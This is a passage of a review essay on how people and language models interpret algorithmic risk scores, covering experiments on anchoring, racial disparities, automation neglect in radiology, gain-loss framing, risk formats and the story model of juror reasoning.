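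### Loss aversion or salience

Green and Chen conclude that scores make people more attentive to risk. They do not claim to have measured loss aversion, and their design could not measure it. A loss-aversion factor of λ = 2, applied only to defaults, would double the weight a person gives to defaults. But a person would behave the same way if the percentage on every file reminded them to think about defaults more often.

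The theory that a recommendation becomes the reference point fits the pretrial results but not the loan results. If participants read a high score as advice to detain and a low score as advice to release, loss aversion would lower the threshold for detaining high-scoring defendants and raise it for low-scoring ones, which matches the pretrial pattern. In the loan setting, most scores were probably low, so participants should have read them as advice to approve. They should then have rejected fewer applicants at a given perceived risk, but they rejected more.

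Salience explains the loan result better than loss aversion does. Green and Chen suggest that people already think about danger when they decide on bail, so the score only strengthened that habit, while for government loans it raised a concern that many people did not already have. This is a guess made after seeing the data. A direct test of loss aversion would have to change the reference point while keeping the risk equally prominent. Experiments on wording come closer to that.

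### Accuracy and race

In two earlier experiments, the same researchers, Green and Chen, asked participants only to estimate risk. The first, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), had 554 Mechanical Turk workers each judge 25 defendants. The second, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 1,156 workers judge defendants and 732 judge loans, and varied how the score appeared. Both used the same grading as above, where 1 is perfect.

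| Experiment | People alone | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, pretrial | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Second, pretrial | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| Second, loans | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

In each experiment, seeing the score made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. In the first experiment, only about 24% of those who saw the score were more accurate than it was. People also judged accuracy poorly, which is a problem for human oversight. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their cases.

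To study racial differences, Green and Chen measured the score's influence, meaning how far people's estimates moved towards it. If people estimate 30% without the score and 40% when shown a score of 50%, they have moved halfway, so the influence is 0.5. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was about 26% greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

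The effect on the estimates themselves was small. In those cases, the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race did not predict these higher predictions once Green and Chen accounted for criminal history and other facts. Participants seem to have raised their estimates because of prior arrests and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants and already counted in the score.

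The racial difference was larger in the second experiment. When participants saw a plain score that was higher than the unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The difference shrank from 0.38 to 0.07 when participants had to record their own estimate before seeing the score. That procedure also gave the best accuracy in both settings. Participants were less accurate when they were told the outcome after each case than when they saw the plain score, because many began to guess 0% or 100%.

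Unlike Green and Chen, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, did not find that people used the score differently depending on a defendant's race. They asked 531 Mechanical Turk workers about people sentenced in Pennsylvania. Their score included race as an input and Green and Chen's did not, which may or may not explain the different results. The evidence that lay people use scores differently by race therefore comes mainly from one laboratory.

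### Do people anchor on the score?

Vaccaro and Waldo ran two experiments with COMPAS scores. In the first, 225 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Those who saw only the defendants' profiles were right 54.2% of the time. Those who also saw the COMPAS scores were right 51.0% of the time, and those who saw the scores with a warning about possible racial bias were right 53.5% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time.

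In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other group the score raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants then rated the same defendants themselves. The average rating was 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised scores. So people used the scores, even though unaltered scores had not made them more accurate.

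Vaccaro and Waldo call this anchoring, but sensible trust would look similar, because someone who believes that COMPAS scores contain useful information should give a higher rating when the score is higher. The experiment does show that participants failed to notice, or to correct fully for, scores that were wrong by three points.

Fogliato and colleagues tested anchoring more directly by varying when participants saw the score. One group saw the profile and score together. The other first gave an estimate from the profile alone, then saw the score and could revise. Anchoring should have pulled the estimates of the group that saw both together closer to the score, but they were farther from it, with an average gap of 16.1 points compared with 13.3 for the group that answered first. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in accuracy, unlike Green and Chen, whose participants did better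 when they answered first.

How much a score affects people also depends on the question they are asked. After seeing the score, people in the second group moved their percentage estimates an average of 37% of the way towards it, but they changed their yes-or-no prediction of a new arrest in only 10% of cases.

### Judges and officials

Professionals might handle scores better than people paid a few dollars to read profiles. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested 340 American judges in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020). Each judge sentenced a man convicted of a drug offense to probation, jail or prison. The man was either a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The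 role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reports how likely judges were to choose jail or prison.

| Defendant | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The average over the two men was about 53% in both columns, so anyone who ignored wealth would have concluded that the risk assessment had no effect.

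Skeem and colleagues think that a judge who is considering blame may see poverty as a hardship that partly excuses the crime, while a judge who is considering future crime may see it as a sign of danger. The risk assessment may have shifted judges' attention from blame to future crime. The researchers also suggest that stereotypes led judges to read the same score as a higher risk for the poorer man. The experiment cannot show whether judges gave more weight to risk or believed the poorer man's risk was higher, because they did not estimate the risk.

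The result needs some caution. If equal numbers of judges read each version, each percentage is based on about 85 people and has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The researchers did not predict the reversal; they had tentatively expected that wealth would not change the effect of the assessment. They also chose a borderline case with a moderate to high risk, where such influences are strongest, and say that the experiment may overstate the effect.

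Dutch experiments have examined a related tendency, *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants predictions to use in decisions about school teachers' employment. Their first study, with 605 people, compared responses to the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found no more deference to the algorithm than to the expert. Across their studies, participants tended to override an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes.

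The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent national scandal over benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. That is plausible, but they did not test officials before the scandal. Civil servants may always have been less prone to selective adherence, or the earlier finding may have been due to chance.

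In *selective adherence*, officials compare advice with a stereotype, but professionals also compare it with their own view of the case. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these confirmed their professional judgment. An official who follows only the advice they already agree with provides little oversight and benefits little from the advice.

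### Doctors who use AI too little and still follow its mistakes

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how radiologists combine AI predictions with what they know. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The predictions were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of a given disease. The researchers graded the answers against the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

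The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, also improved performance, so the radiologists had useful information to add but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

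Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the two opinions as independent, although both came partly from the same image.

For example, suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the scan. A radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds of disease to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI reaches 80% from the same shadow. Two independent findings of this strength would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the AI's estimate adds no new evidence, so the probability is still 80%. A judge could also count evidence twice by raising a defendant's risk because of prior arrests that the score already includes.

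Agarwal and colleagues prove that in their model, people who only underweight the AI's prediction are still better off with it than without it, but ignoring the overlap can leave them worse off for some combinations of evidence. Given the mistakes observed in the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

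*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect when participants received qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities. They gave too much weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate than people.

Other medical experiments seem to show the opposite. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians were right on 63% of the cases that the AI got wrong when they worked alone, and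 on 53% when they saw its predictions.

These results are compatible with automation neglect. Suppose a doctor should give the AI's estimate 70% of the weight but gives it only 50%. The doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease, and the AI wrongly puts it at 90%. The doctor's estimate rises to 55%, enough to change the diagnosis if the cut-off is 50%. Over many cases this doctor uses the AI too little, yet its mistakes still mislead them. Studies tend to find too much trust in the AI when they plant wrong advice, and too little when the AI is more accurate than most participants.

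### From crowd workers to courtrooms

Most of the courtroom evidence comes from people who had little at stake. Participants in the study by Fogliato and colleagues spent an average of 15 seconds on each case, with a median of 10. About 900 of the 1,438 workers who tried the survey had already failed an attention check. A wrong answer cost participants at most 20 cents of their bonus, and their answers did not affect any defendant. Loss aversion and fear of blame should be weakest here, so a small effect among crowd workers does not rule out a larger one among judges.

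People do not simply defer to algorithms when the stakes are real, either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 389 radiologists at work in a large hospital system. The radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it cleared but only 84% of those it flagged.

The profiles in these experiments also contained little information. Green and Chen listed seven facts about each defendant, but the score had already used five of them, and the other two were race and gender. Participants had almost nothing useful to add, so they did worse than the score, as one would expect. A judge who hears from the defendant and both lawyers may know something that the score doesn't include, as the radiologists did when they had a clinical history. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether judges should override scores.

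Some conclusions depend on whether researchers ask for yes-or-no predictions or derive them from percentages. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants for both the percentage risk of a new arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. In 26% of the cases where participants put the risk below 50%, they still predicted an arrest. The false positive rate was 49.2% using the yes-or-no answers, but 40.8% using percentages converted at a 50% cut-off. Green and Chen used the same cut-off to calculate false positive rates in their first 2019 experiment, so those rates may not match the yes-or-no predictions participants would have made.

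A prediction also differs from a decision. In the Pennsylvania records, judges incarcerated 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanors, although the rates of new arrest were almost the same (47% and 45%). The judges were presumably responding to the seriousness of the offense. Green and Chen's 2021 experiment is one of the few in which lay people made decisions, so despite its weaknesses, it is more relevant to courts than the prediction studies.

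Green and Chen give two reasons why results from lay participants may also apply to professionals. Earlier research found that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases as other people, and that traders can be more loss-averse than students. Their own lay participants had also behaved much like judges in places that use risk scores, for example by responding to scores in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. They add that a laboratory test can reveal a problem before an agency adopts a tool, whereas field data are available only after the tool has affected many people.

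The first reason is fairly strong, and the experiment with 340 judges supports it. The second is weaker, because Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce the racial pattern in the laboratory. Neither reason establishes how large the effect would be among professionals, so the shift of 8.3 points among Mechanical Turk workers could be larger, smaller or absent among loan officers. Green and Chen cite a study in which experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts than lay people did, and fieldwork in which judges resisted scores because they disliked the idea of a tool replacing or monitoring them.

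## Experiments that change only the wording or format

Some researchers give all participants the same facts and change only the words or the format, so any difference between the groups' decisions is a framing effect. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, participants who saw a score had more information than those who did not.

### The disease problem

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under program A, while program B had a one-in-three chance that nobody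 would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both groups faced the same choice, because 400 of the 600 die if 200 live. Yet 72% of the group that read about lives saved chose program A, compared with 22% of the group that read about deaths.

Prospect theory explains this by a change of reference point. If the text counts lives saved, the reference point is that everyone dies, and each survivor is a gain. If it counts deaths, the reference point is that everyone lives, and each death is a loss. Diminishing sensitivity then pushes the two groups in opposite directions. With the average exponents given earlier, 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, and leaving out the theory's adjustment of probabilities:

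- Saving 200 for certain is worth 200^0.67, or about 35. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 1/3 × 600^0.67, or about 24. The sure option is better.
- Losing 400 for certain is worth −λ × 400^0.71, or about −70λ. A two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −λ × 2/3 × 600^0.71, or about −63λ. The gamble is better.

The loss-aversion factor λ multiplies both options in the second comparison, so it cancels out. The disease problem is therefore evidence that words can move a reference point, but not of loss aversion. Diminishing sensitivity, which McLaughlin and Spiess's model leaves out, explains the whole effect.

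The framing effect replicates well, though it is smaller than in the original 1981 experiment. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect was significant in 86% of the samples, and its overall size was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports similar sizes from other large studies and calculates that 0.60 corresponds to the difference between 36% and 64%.

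The psychologist David Mandel suspected that the result came from ambiguous wording. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make program A really better in the first version. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the groups shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated his test with about two and a half times as many people and found a strong effect even with the extra word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had found the same in his classes.

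| Version | Chose the sure option, "saved" | Chose the sure option, "die" |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% |
| More than 40 similar studies, pooled | 63% | 41% |
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% |

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the disease problem on people living through a real epidemic. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a larger effect than usual, though it varied a good deal by country. But *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) asked 1,000 Americans to choose a COVID policy for their own state and found a gap of only about 5 points, which could be due to chance. Gaines's version repeated the number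 600 in the "saved" text, which perhaps made it easier to see that the options had the same average outcome. That can't be the whole explanation, because his results differed most from the original in the "deaths" version. Gaines also notes that most other replications from 2020 did find the effect.

### How a risk score differs from the disease problem

A risk score can be reworded from "a 20% chance of a new arrest" to "an 80% chance of no new arrest". Kühberger calls this attribute framing, which describes one feature of a thing positively or negatively, as with the beef labels mentioned earlier. It is the nearest equivalent to describing a choice between a sure loss and a gamble in two ways, since a judge who reads a risk score does not face that choice.

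Prospect theory does not predict attribute framing, because no option has become more or less risky. The usual explanation is that a word like "arrest" brings bad things to mind, which affects how the reader sees the defendant. Rachev and colleagues mention another account of framing in general, in which readers draw reasonable conclusions from the choice of words. A psychiatrist who testifies that a patient has "a 74% chance of not being violent" may well favor release, so it is reasonable to infer that from the wording. Readers may make the same inference from a computer's report, even if the computer prints the same sentence for every case.

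There is less evidence for attribute framing than for the disease problem, and much of it concerns shopping. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, in which positive wording improved people's attitudes a lot (0.82 standard deviations) but barely changed what they intended to do (0.05). If judges respond the same way, a score's wording could make a defendant seem more dangerous without changing the court's order. Experiments on risk scores therefore need to measure decisions as well as impressions.

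### Percentages and frequencies

The clearest sign that format affects professionals comes from forensic clinicians, who assess patients for courts and secure hospitals. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of patients hospitalized with mental disorders, estimated how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge, and rated the patient's risk as low, medium or high.

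Clinicians who answered in frequencies, such as "10 out of 100", gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in percentages. But for the same estimate, they rated the patient's risk as higher. When clinicians were given an estimate instead of making one, Slovic and colleagues found that "2 out of 10" led to much higher risk ratings than "20%".

The format also affected decisions. According to a secondhand account of the study by the software company Turtl, twice as many clinicians refused to discharge the same patient when they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would commit violence as when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

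Perceived risk cannot explain this pattern, because the clinicians who thought in frequencies judged violence to be less likely. A given probability alarmed them more, so the format seems to have lowered their decision threshold. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to frightening images. Readers of "20 out of 100" can picture 20 violent people, whereas "20%" describes one patient who will probably harm nobody.

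They also found that clinicians gave lower estimates when the answer scale had more room for small probabilities. Neither using frequencies nor training the clinicians to make such estimates removed this effect. Measurements of perceived risk therefore depend partly on the answer scale.

If images are the cause, other ways of producing them should have the same effect. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, tested this with 226 experienced clinical psychologists who had a professional interest in forensic work. They varied the risk format and whether the description of the possible violence was vivid or pallid. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

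This supports the explanation less than it might seem to. With two formats, two descriptions and two kinds of workplace, the 226 people fall into eight groups of about 28 on average, so a difference between workplaces could easily arise by chance. A vivid description may also suggest worse violence than a pallid one, which is a good reason for caution. Still, it is not reassuring that forensic psychologists, the group most likely to read such estimates at work, were the only ones in this study who responded to the format.

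### Chance of harm and chance of no harm

Scurich and John (2011) tested attribute framing in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*. Civil commitment means holding someone with a mental illness in hospital against their will, usually because they might be dangerous. Participants generally chose commitment when they read that a person had a 26% probability of violence, but release when they read that the same person had a 74% probability of no violence. The difference was greatest at moderate levels of risk.

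Court staff did not respond in this way in a later experiment. Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, gave 246 people who work on pretrial cases short descriptions of a defendant. The descriptions varied in four ways:

- the risk assessment gave the chance of success or the chance of failure
- the number was a probability or a frequency
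- the risk was low or high
- the defendant was Black or white

Neither the success-or-failure wording nor the format significantly affected whether people recommended release with or without conditions. This was true overall and for each race.

Chance is one possible reason for the different results. If each person in the pretrial study made one recommendation and half saw each wording, the comparison has a margin of error of about 12 points. The study would very probably have detected an effect of 22 points, as in the pooled disease studies, but would usually have missed one of 10 points. It is therefore good evidence against a large effect of wording on these decisions, but provides little evidence about a small one.

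The levels of risk tested may matter more. Suppose one wording leads people to choose commitment above a 22% risk and the other above 30%. The wording then changes their decision for someone with a 26% risk, but not for someone with a 10% or 60% risk. Zottola and colleagues tested only low and high risk, so they would have missed an effect confined to the middle, where it would do the most harm because the right decision is least obvious.

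The stakes also differ between the tasks. Commitment takes away someone's freedom, while the pretrial participants mostly chose between two kinds of release. A person who feels uneasy about a defendant can add a condition with little consequence, so the wording can make less difference.

Familiarity might protect court staff as well. Kühberger cites research in which attribute framing shrank or disappeared once people had tried a product. Someone who has read hundreds of risk assessments may know what an 80% chance of success looks like. The forensic psychologists are an exception, because their experience went with more sensitivity to format. A possible explanation, which no experiment has tested, is that pretrial staff mostly see cases end without incident, while staff in forensic facilities work with people who have been violent.

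A simpler explanation may be that many participants paid little attention to the risk assessment. In the pretrial study, participants were more likely to add conditions for high-risk than for low-risk defendants if the defendants were white, but not if they were Black. If changing the risk from low to high made no detectable difference for Black defendants, rewording the same risk was unlikely to make one. Inattention cannot explain the result for white defendants, because the level of risk affected those decisions even though the wording did not.

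These experiments don't establish whether loss aversion affects how people read scores. "A 26% probability of violence" may set a different reference point than "a 74% probability of no violence", but it also emphasizes violence, so salience could explain the result, as it could in Green and Chen's loan experiment.

### Labels, single numbers and ranges

Many tools attach a word such as "high" to the number or replace the number with it. *Risk assessment communication difficulties* (Krauss, Cook and Klapatch, 2018) compared words with numbers in a simulated hearing on whether to confine a man as a sexually violent predator. The mock jurors heard expert testimony based on the Static-99R, which scores the risk of reoffending by men convicted of sex offenses. The expert gave one of four levels of risk, as either a verbal label or a numerical probability.

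Jurors chose confinement more often as the risk rose when the expert used labels, but not when the expert used numbers. But jurors generally overestimated the risk of reoffending, most of all when the expert used a label for a higher risk. They also didn't distinguish well between the four levels. They seem to have sorted them into "low" and "high", which loses much of the benefit of a score with several levels.

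These results make sense if jurors can't tell whether a given percentage is high. With a label they don't have to, because someone has already decided which probabilities count as "high". The label is therefore partly a recommendation. A judge who reads only "high risk" would probably not guess that most people with the highest new-arrest score in New Mexico had no new arrest.

Other ways of giving context also change how people read a score. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* describes a 2014 study by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues, in which prospective jurors drew different conclusions from the same score depending on whether they read a risk category, a comparison with other offenders or the results for a reference group.

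A single percentage can also make a risk estimate look more certain than the data justify. *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, a student project by Rodriguez at George Mason University, tested a range as an alternative. The 298 participants were judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defense attorneys, averaging 11 years' experience of pretrial cases. About half encountered risk assessments daily. Each participant read about a defendant charged with either a violent or a nonviolent offense, whose risk was given as 30%, 40%, 50% or 30–50%.

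Neither the range nor the number itself made a significant difference to decisions about release. The second result is more surprising, since a defendant with a 50% risk is far more likely to fail than one with a 30% risk. When participants explained their decisions, they often mentioned the defendant's risk but seldom the risk value they had read. Rodriguez asks whether court staff give these values much weight.

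The result could also be due to the small sample. Only about 75 people saw each version of the number, so a comparison between two versions has a margin of error of around 16 points. Rodriguez acknowledges that the study may have been too small to detect small effects, and that participants passed the invitation on to people they knew, which could have made the sample unrepresentative. The percentage also appeared alongside a risk level. If participants relied on the level, as the mock jurors did with labels, they had little reason to look at the number or notice that it was a range. A researcher would have to leave out the risk level to find out whether ranges make people less certain.

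### Orders and descriptions

Designers can also choose whether a system describes a risk or tells the reader what to do about it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that compared these options with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022), an article published by MIT, explains how the experiment worked.

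Participants read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The summaries indicated whether the man was white or African American, and some mentioned that he was Muslim. Participants had to call the police if they thought the man was likely to turn violent, and send medical help if they did not.

One group decided without advice. The other four received either prescriptive or descriptive advice from either a biased or an unbiased AI model. The biased model was more likely to recommend the police for African American and Muslim men. Prescriptive advice told participants to call the police or to get medical help. Descriptive advice flagged only the calls where the model predicted a risk of violence. Participants did not know which model they had, or that a model might be biased.

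Without advice, participants treated the groups of men alike. When a biased model gave prescriptive advice, they called the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Clinicians followed the biased advice as much as lay people did. When the same model gave flags instead, participants' decisions stayed unbiased.

The flag and the order contained the same information, because the instructions had already told participants to call the police if violence was likely. The difference in participants' decisions must therefore come from the form of the advice. Hammaad Adam, who led the study, suggests that an order leaves little room for doubt, while a description lets people consider the situation for themselves.

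The result also fits McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, since an order is a clearer reference point than a flag. But the experiment can't show whether the result comes from a penalty for going against advice or from a belief that an order reflects a more confident prediction.

Another possible explanation for the flags' success is that people ignored them. Ignoring a flag avoids the bias of a biased model, but it also discards any useful information the flag contains. People in this experiment were already unbiased without advice, so advice could add bias but not reduce it. In bail decisions, where a score is often more accurate than the person reading it, advice that is easy to ignore might protect defendants from the tool's errors but lose some of the benefit of its accuracy.

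These results suggest that a court's choice between showing a bare score and printing a recommendation may matter more than its choice between "20%" and "20 out of 100". The number's format affected forensic clinicians but not pretrial staff, whereas an explicit recommendation swayed both clinicians and lay people. However, the evidence on recommendations comes from a single experiment, which involved emergency calls rather than decisions about jailing defendants.

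### When a language model gives the advice

An official might also ask a language model what a score means. The score's wording can then affect the model's answer, and through it the official's decision, even if the official never sees that wording.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in October. They wrote 240 scenarios in which someone considers an action involving health, money, careers, or legal or consumer rights. Each scenario came with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. Each had a gain version, which gave that chance, and a loss version, which gave the chance that the good outcome would not happen. The models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

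Changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, but it turned a "yes" into a "no", or the reverse, in only 0.63%. Most often, a model answered "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version. The next most common change was from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts towards caution made up 92% of the changes. In a smaller test with three of the models, repeating the same prompt changed the answer only about 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the wording changed. Randomness therefore does not explain the result.

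Human readers could notice the difference. Three people who did not know which wording a model had received rated 140 pairs of answers on a five-point scale. They rated the answers to loss versions as presenting more risk (3.51 versus 3.24 on average) and as more directive (3.55 versus 3.23). An official might therefore get a more alarming explanation that also sounds more like an order.

Loss wording had a larger effect when a good outcome was less likely. It raised the models' own risk ratings, also on a five-point scale, by 0.54 points when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. The New Mexico defendants were closer to the 80% case, which is mildly reassuring, although none of the scenarios was about detention.

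When Zhang and colleagues gave the models both the chance of success and the chance of failure, recommendations changed in 6.7% of cases instead of 34.2%. Telling the models to base their answers on the underlying probabilities worked less well, with changes in 22.8% of cases. The evidence is mixed on whether stating both outcomes also works for people. Kühberger cites a version of the disease problem that mentioned both the saved and the dead, and the framing effect disappeared. In the COVID version, however, Gaines found that people who read both descriptions chose the sure option more often than those who read either one alone.

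In a November study, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave language models problems closer to the original disease problem. They collected 11,519 choices between a sure option and a gamble, in scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. All six models chose the sure option less often when outcomes were worded as losses rather than gains, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

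Loss wording made these models take more risks but made the models in the October study more cautious, because the tasks differed. In the disease problem, loss wording makes a certain loss look bad, and the gamble offers a chance to avoid it. In the October scenarios, the loss wording applied to the action being considered, and the cautious answer was to advise against it. A risk score is more like the October scenarios, so anyone who applied the disease problem directly to bail would wrongly expect loss wording to increase risk-taking.

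Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four cards with further details before choosing. For GPT-4.1, the gap fell from 62 points without cards to 4 points with a limit of four, but for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 60 to 66. The improvements are hard to interpret because most of the cards counted against the gamble and may simply have pushed the models towards the sure option. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 19 points less often in the loss scenarios, and when they opened more, there was no clear gap. The cards may not have caused this difference, because the students decided how many to open, and the loss scenarios always came last and covered different topics.

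All but one of the models in the two studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered directly, and they cite work by Ge and colleagues in which gain and loss wording had little effect on the risky choices of models that reason before answering. That result may not hold for advice. The October study included two such models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each changed its recommendation in about a third of cases. A model that handles the disease problem consistently could still give a judge different advice about the same defendant, depending on whether the score is expressed in terms of arrests or their absence.

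## Experiments that set a story beside the score

Judges read police reports and victims' statements alongside a risk score, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory studies tend to leave this material out, giving participants only facts that are relevant to risk and consistent from case to case. In a few experiments, participants have read such accounts of the person along with the score.

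### How jurors turn evidence into a story

The best-known account of how people handle such material is the story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed to explain jurors' verdicts. Their paper *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986) argues that jurors first organize the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits it best.

*The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) describes how jurors turn evidence into a story. Evidence at a trial comes out of order and has gaps. Jurors arrange it as a sequence of events linked by people's motives and goals, and fill the gaps using what they know about similar events and about what a complete story needs. They then base their decision on the story instead of the original evidence.

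How much jurors trust a story depends on three things:

- *Coverage* is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- *Coherence* is whether the story avoids contradictions, matches what usually happens in the world and has all its parts.
- *Uniqueness* is whether it is the only coherent story available.

This list does not include how often similar cases end badly. That frequency could affect whether a story seems plausible, but a juror can find a story plausible without knowing any rates.

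The Simpson trial shows how a story can make a statistic irrelevant. The main evidence linking Simpson to the two murders was DNA from bloodstains, which experts presented with the probability of a chance match. One of the defense's stories was that a racist detective had planted blood to frame him. For a juror who believed this, the probability of a chance match no longer mattered, because planted blood would match too. A judge could similarly dismiss a risk score by deciding that the defendant missed court dates during a period of homelessness that is now over. That may be a good reason, and caseworkers give similar ones when they reject scores.

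Hastie and Pennington wrote their reading of the trial after the verdict and call it speculative. Experiments provide firmer support for their model. When researchers made the same evidence easier to arrange as a story, verdicts changed, although people remembered the evidence equally well. The model describes how jurors reconstruct past events. Applying it to bail, where a risk score concerns the future, assumes that judges form a story about a defendant and then extend it forward.

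### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a story never makes it more probable, even if it makes the story feel more complete. The prediction that a defendant will lose his job, start drinking again and miss his court date cannot be more likely than the prediction that he will miss his court date, because whenever the longer prediction comes true, the shorter one does too. Suppose he has a 30% chance of losing his job, a 40% chance of drinking again if he loses it, and a 50% chance of missing court if both happen. The longer prediction then has a 6% chance of coming true (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5). It may still feel more likely than the shorter one because it explains why he would miss court. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

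A detail can also mislead people when it contains no information about risk. Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same score, and 200 of them will be arrested again. According to the police reports, 60 of those 200 shouted at the arresting officer, as did 240 of the other 800, which is 30% of each group. Of the 300 who shouted, 60 will be arrested again, which is 20%, the same rate as for all 1,000 defendants.

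Now suppose a judge forgets the 20% and asks only whether shouting fits the story of a dangerous man better than the story of a harmless man having a bad day. It fits both equally well, so the judge puts the risk at 50%, even though the shouting gives no reason to move from 20%. A judge who thinks a missed harm is twice as bad as a needless detention will jail anyone whose risk seems higher than 33%, and so jails all 300. That means 240 needless detentions. Releasing everyone would have meant 60 missed harms, which this judge considers as bad as 120 needless detentions.

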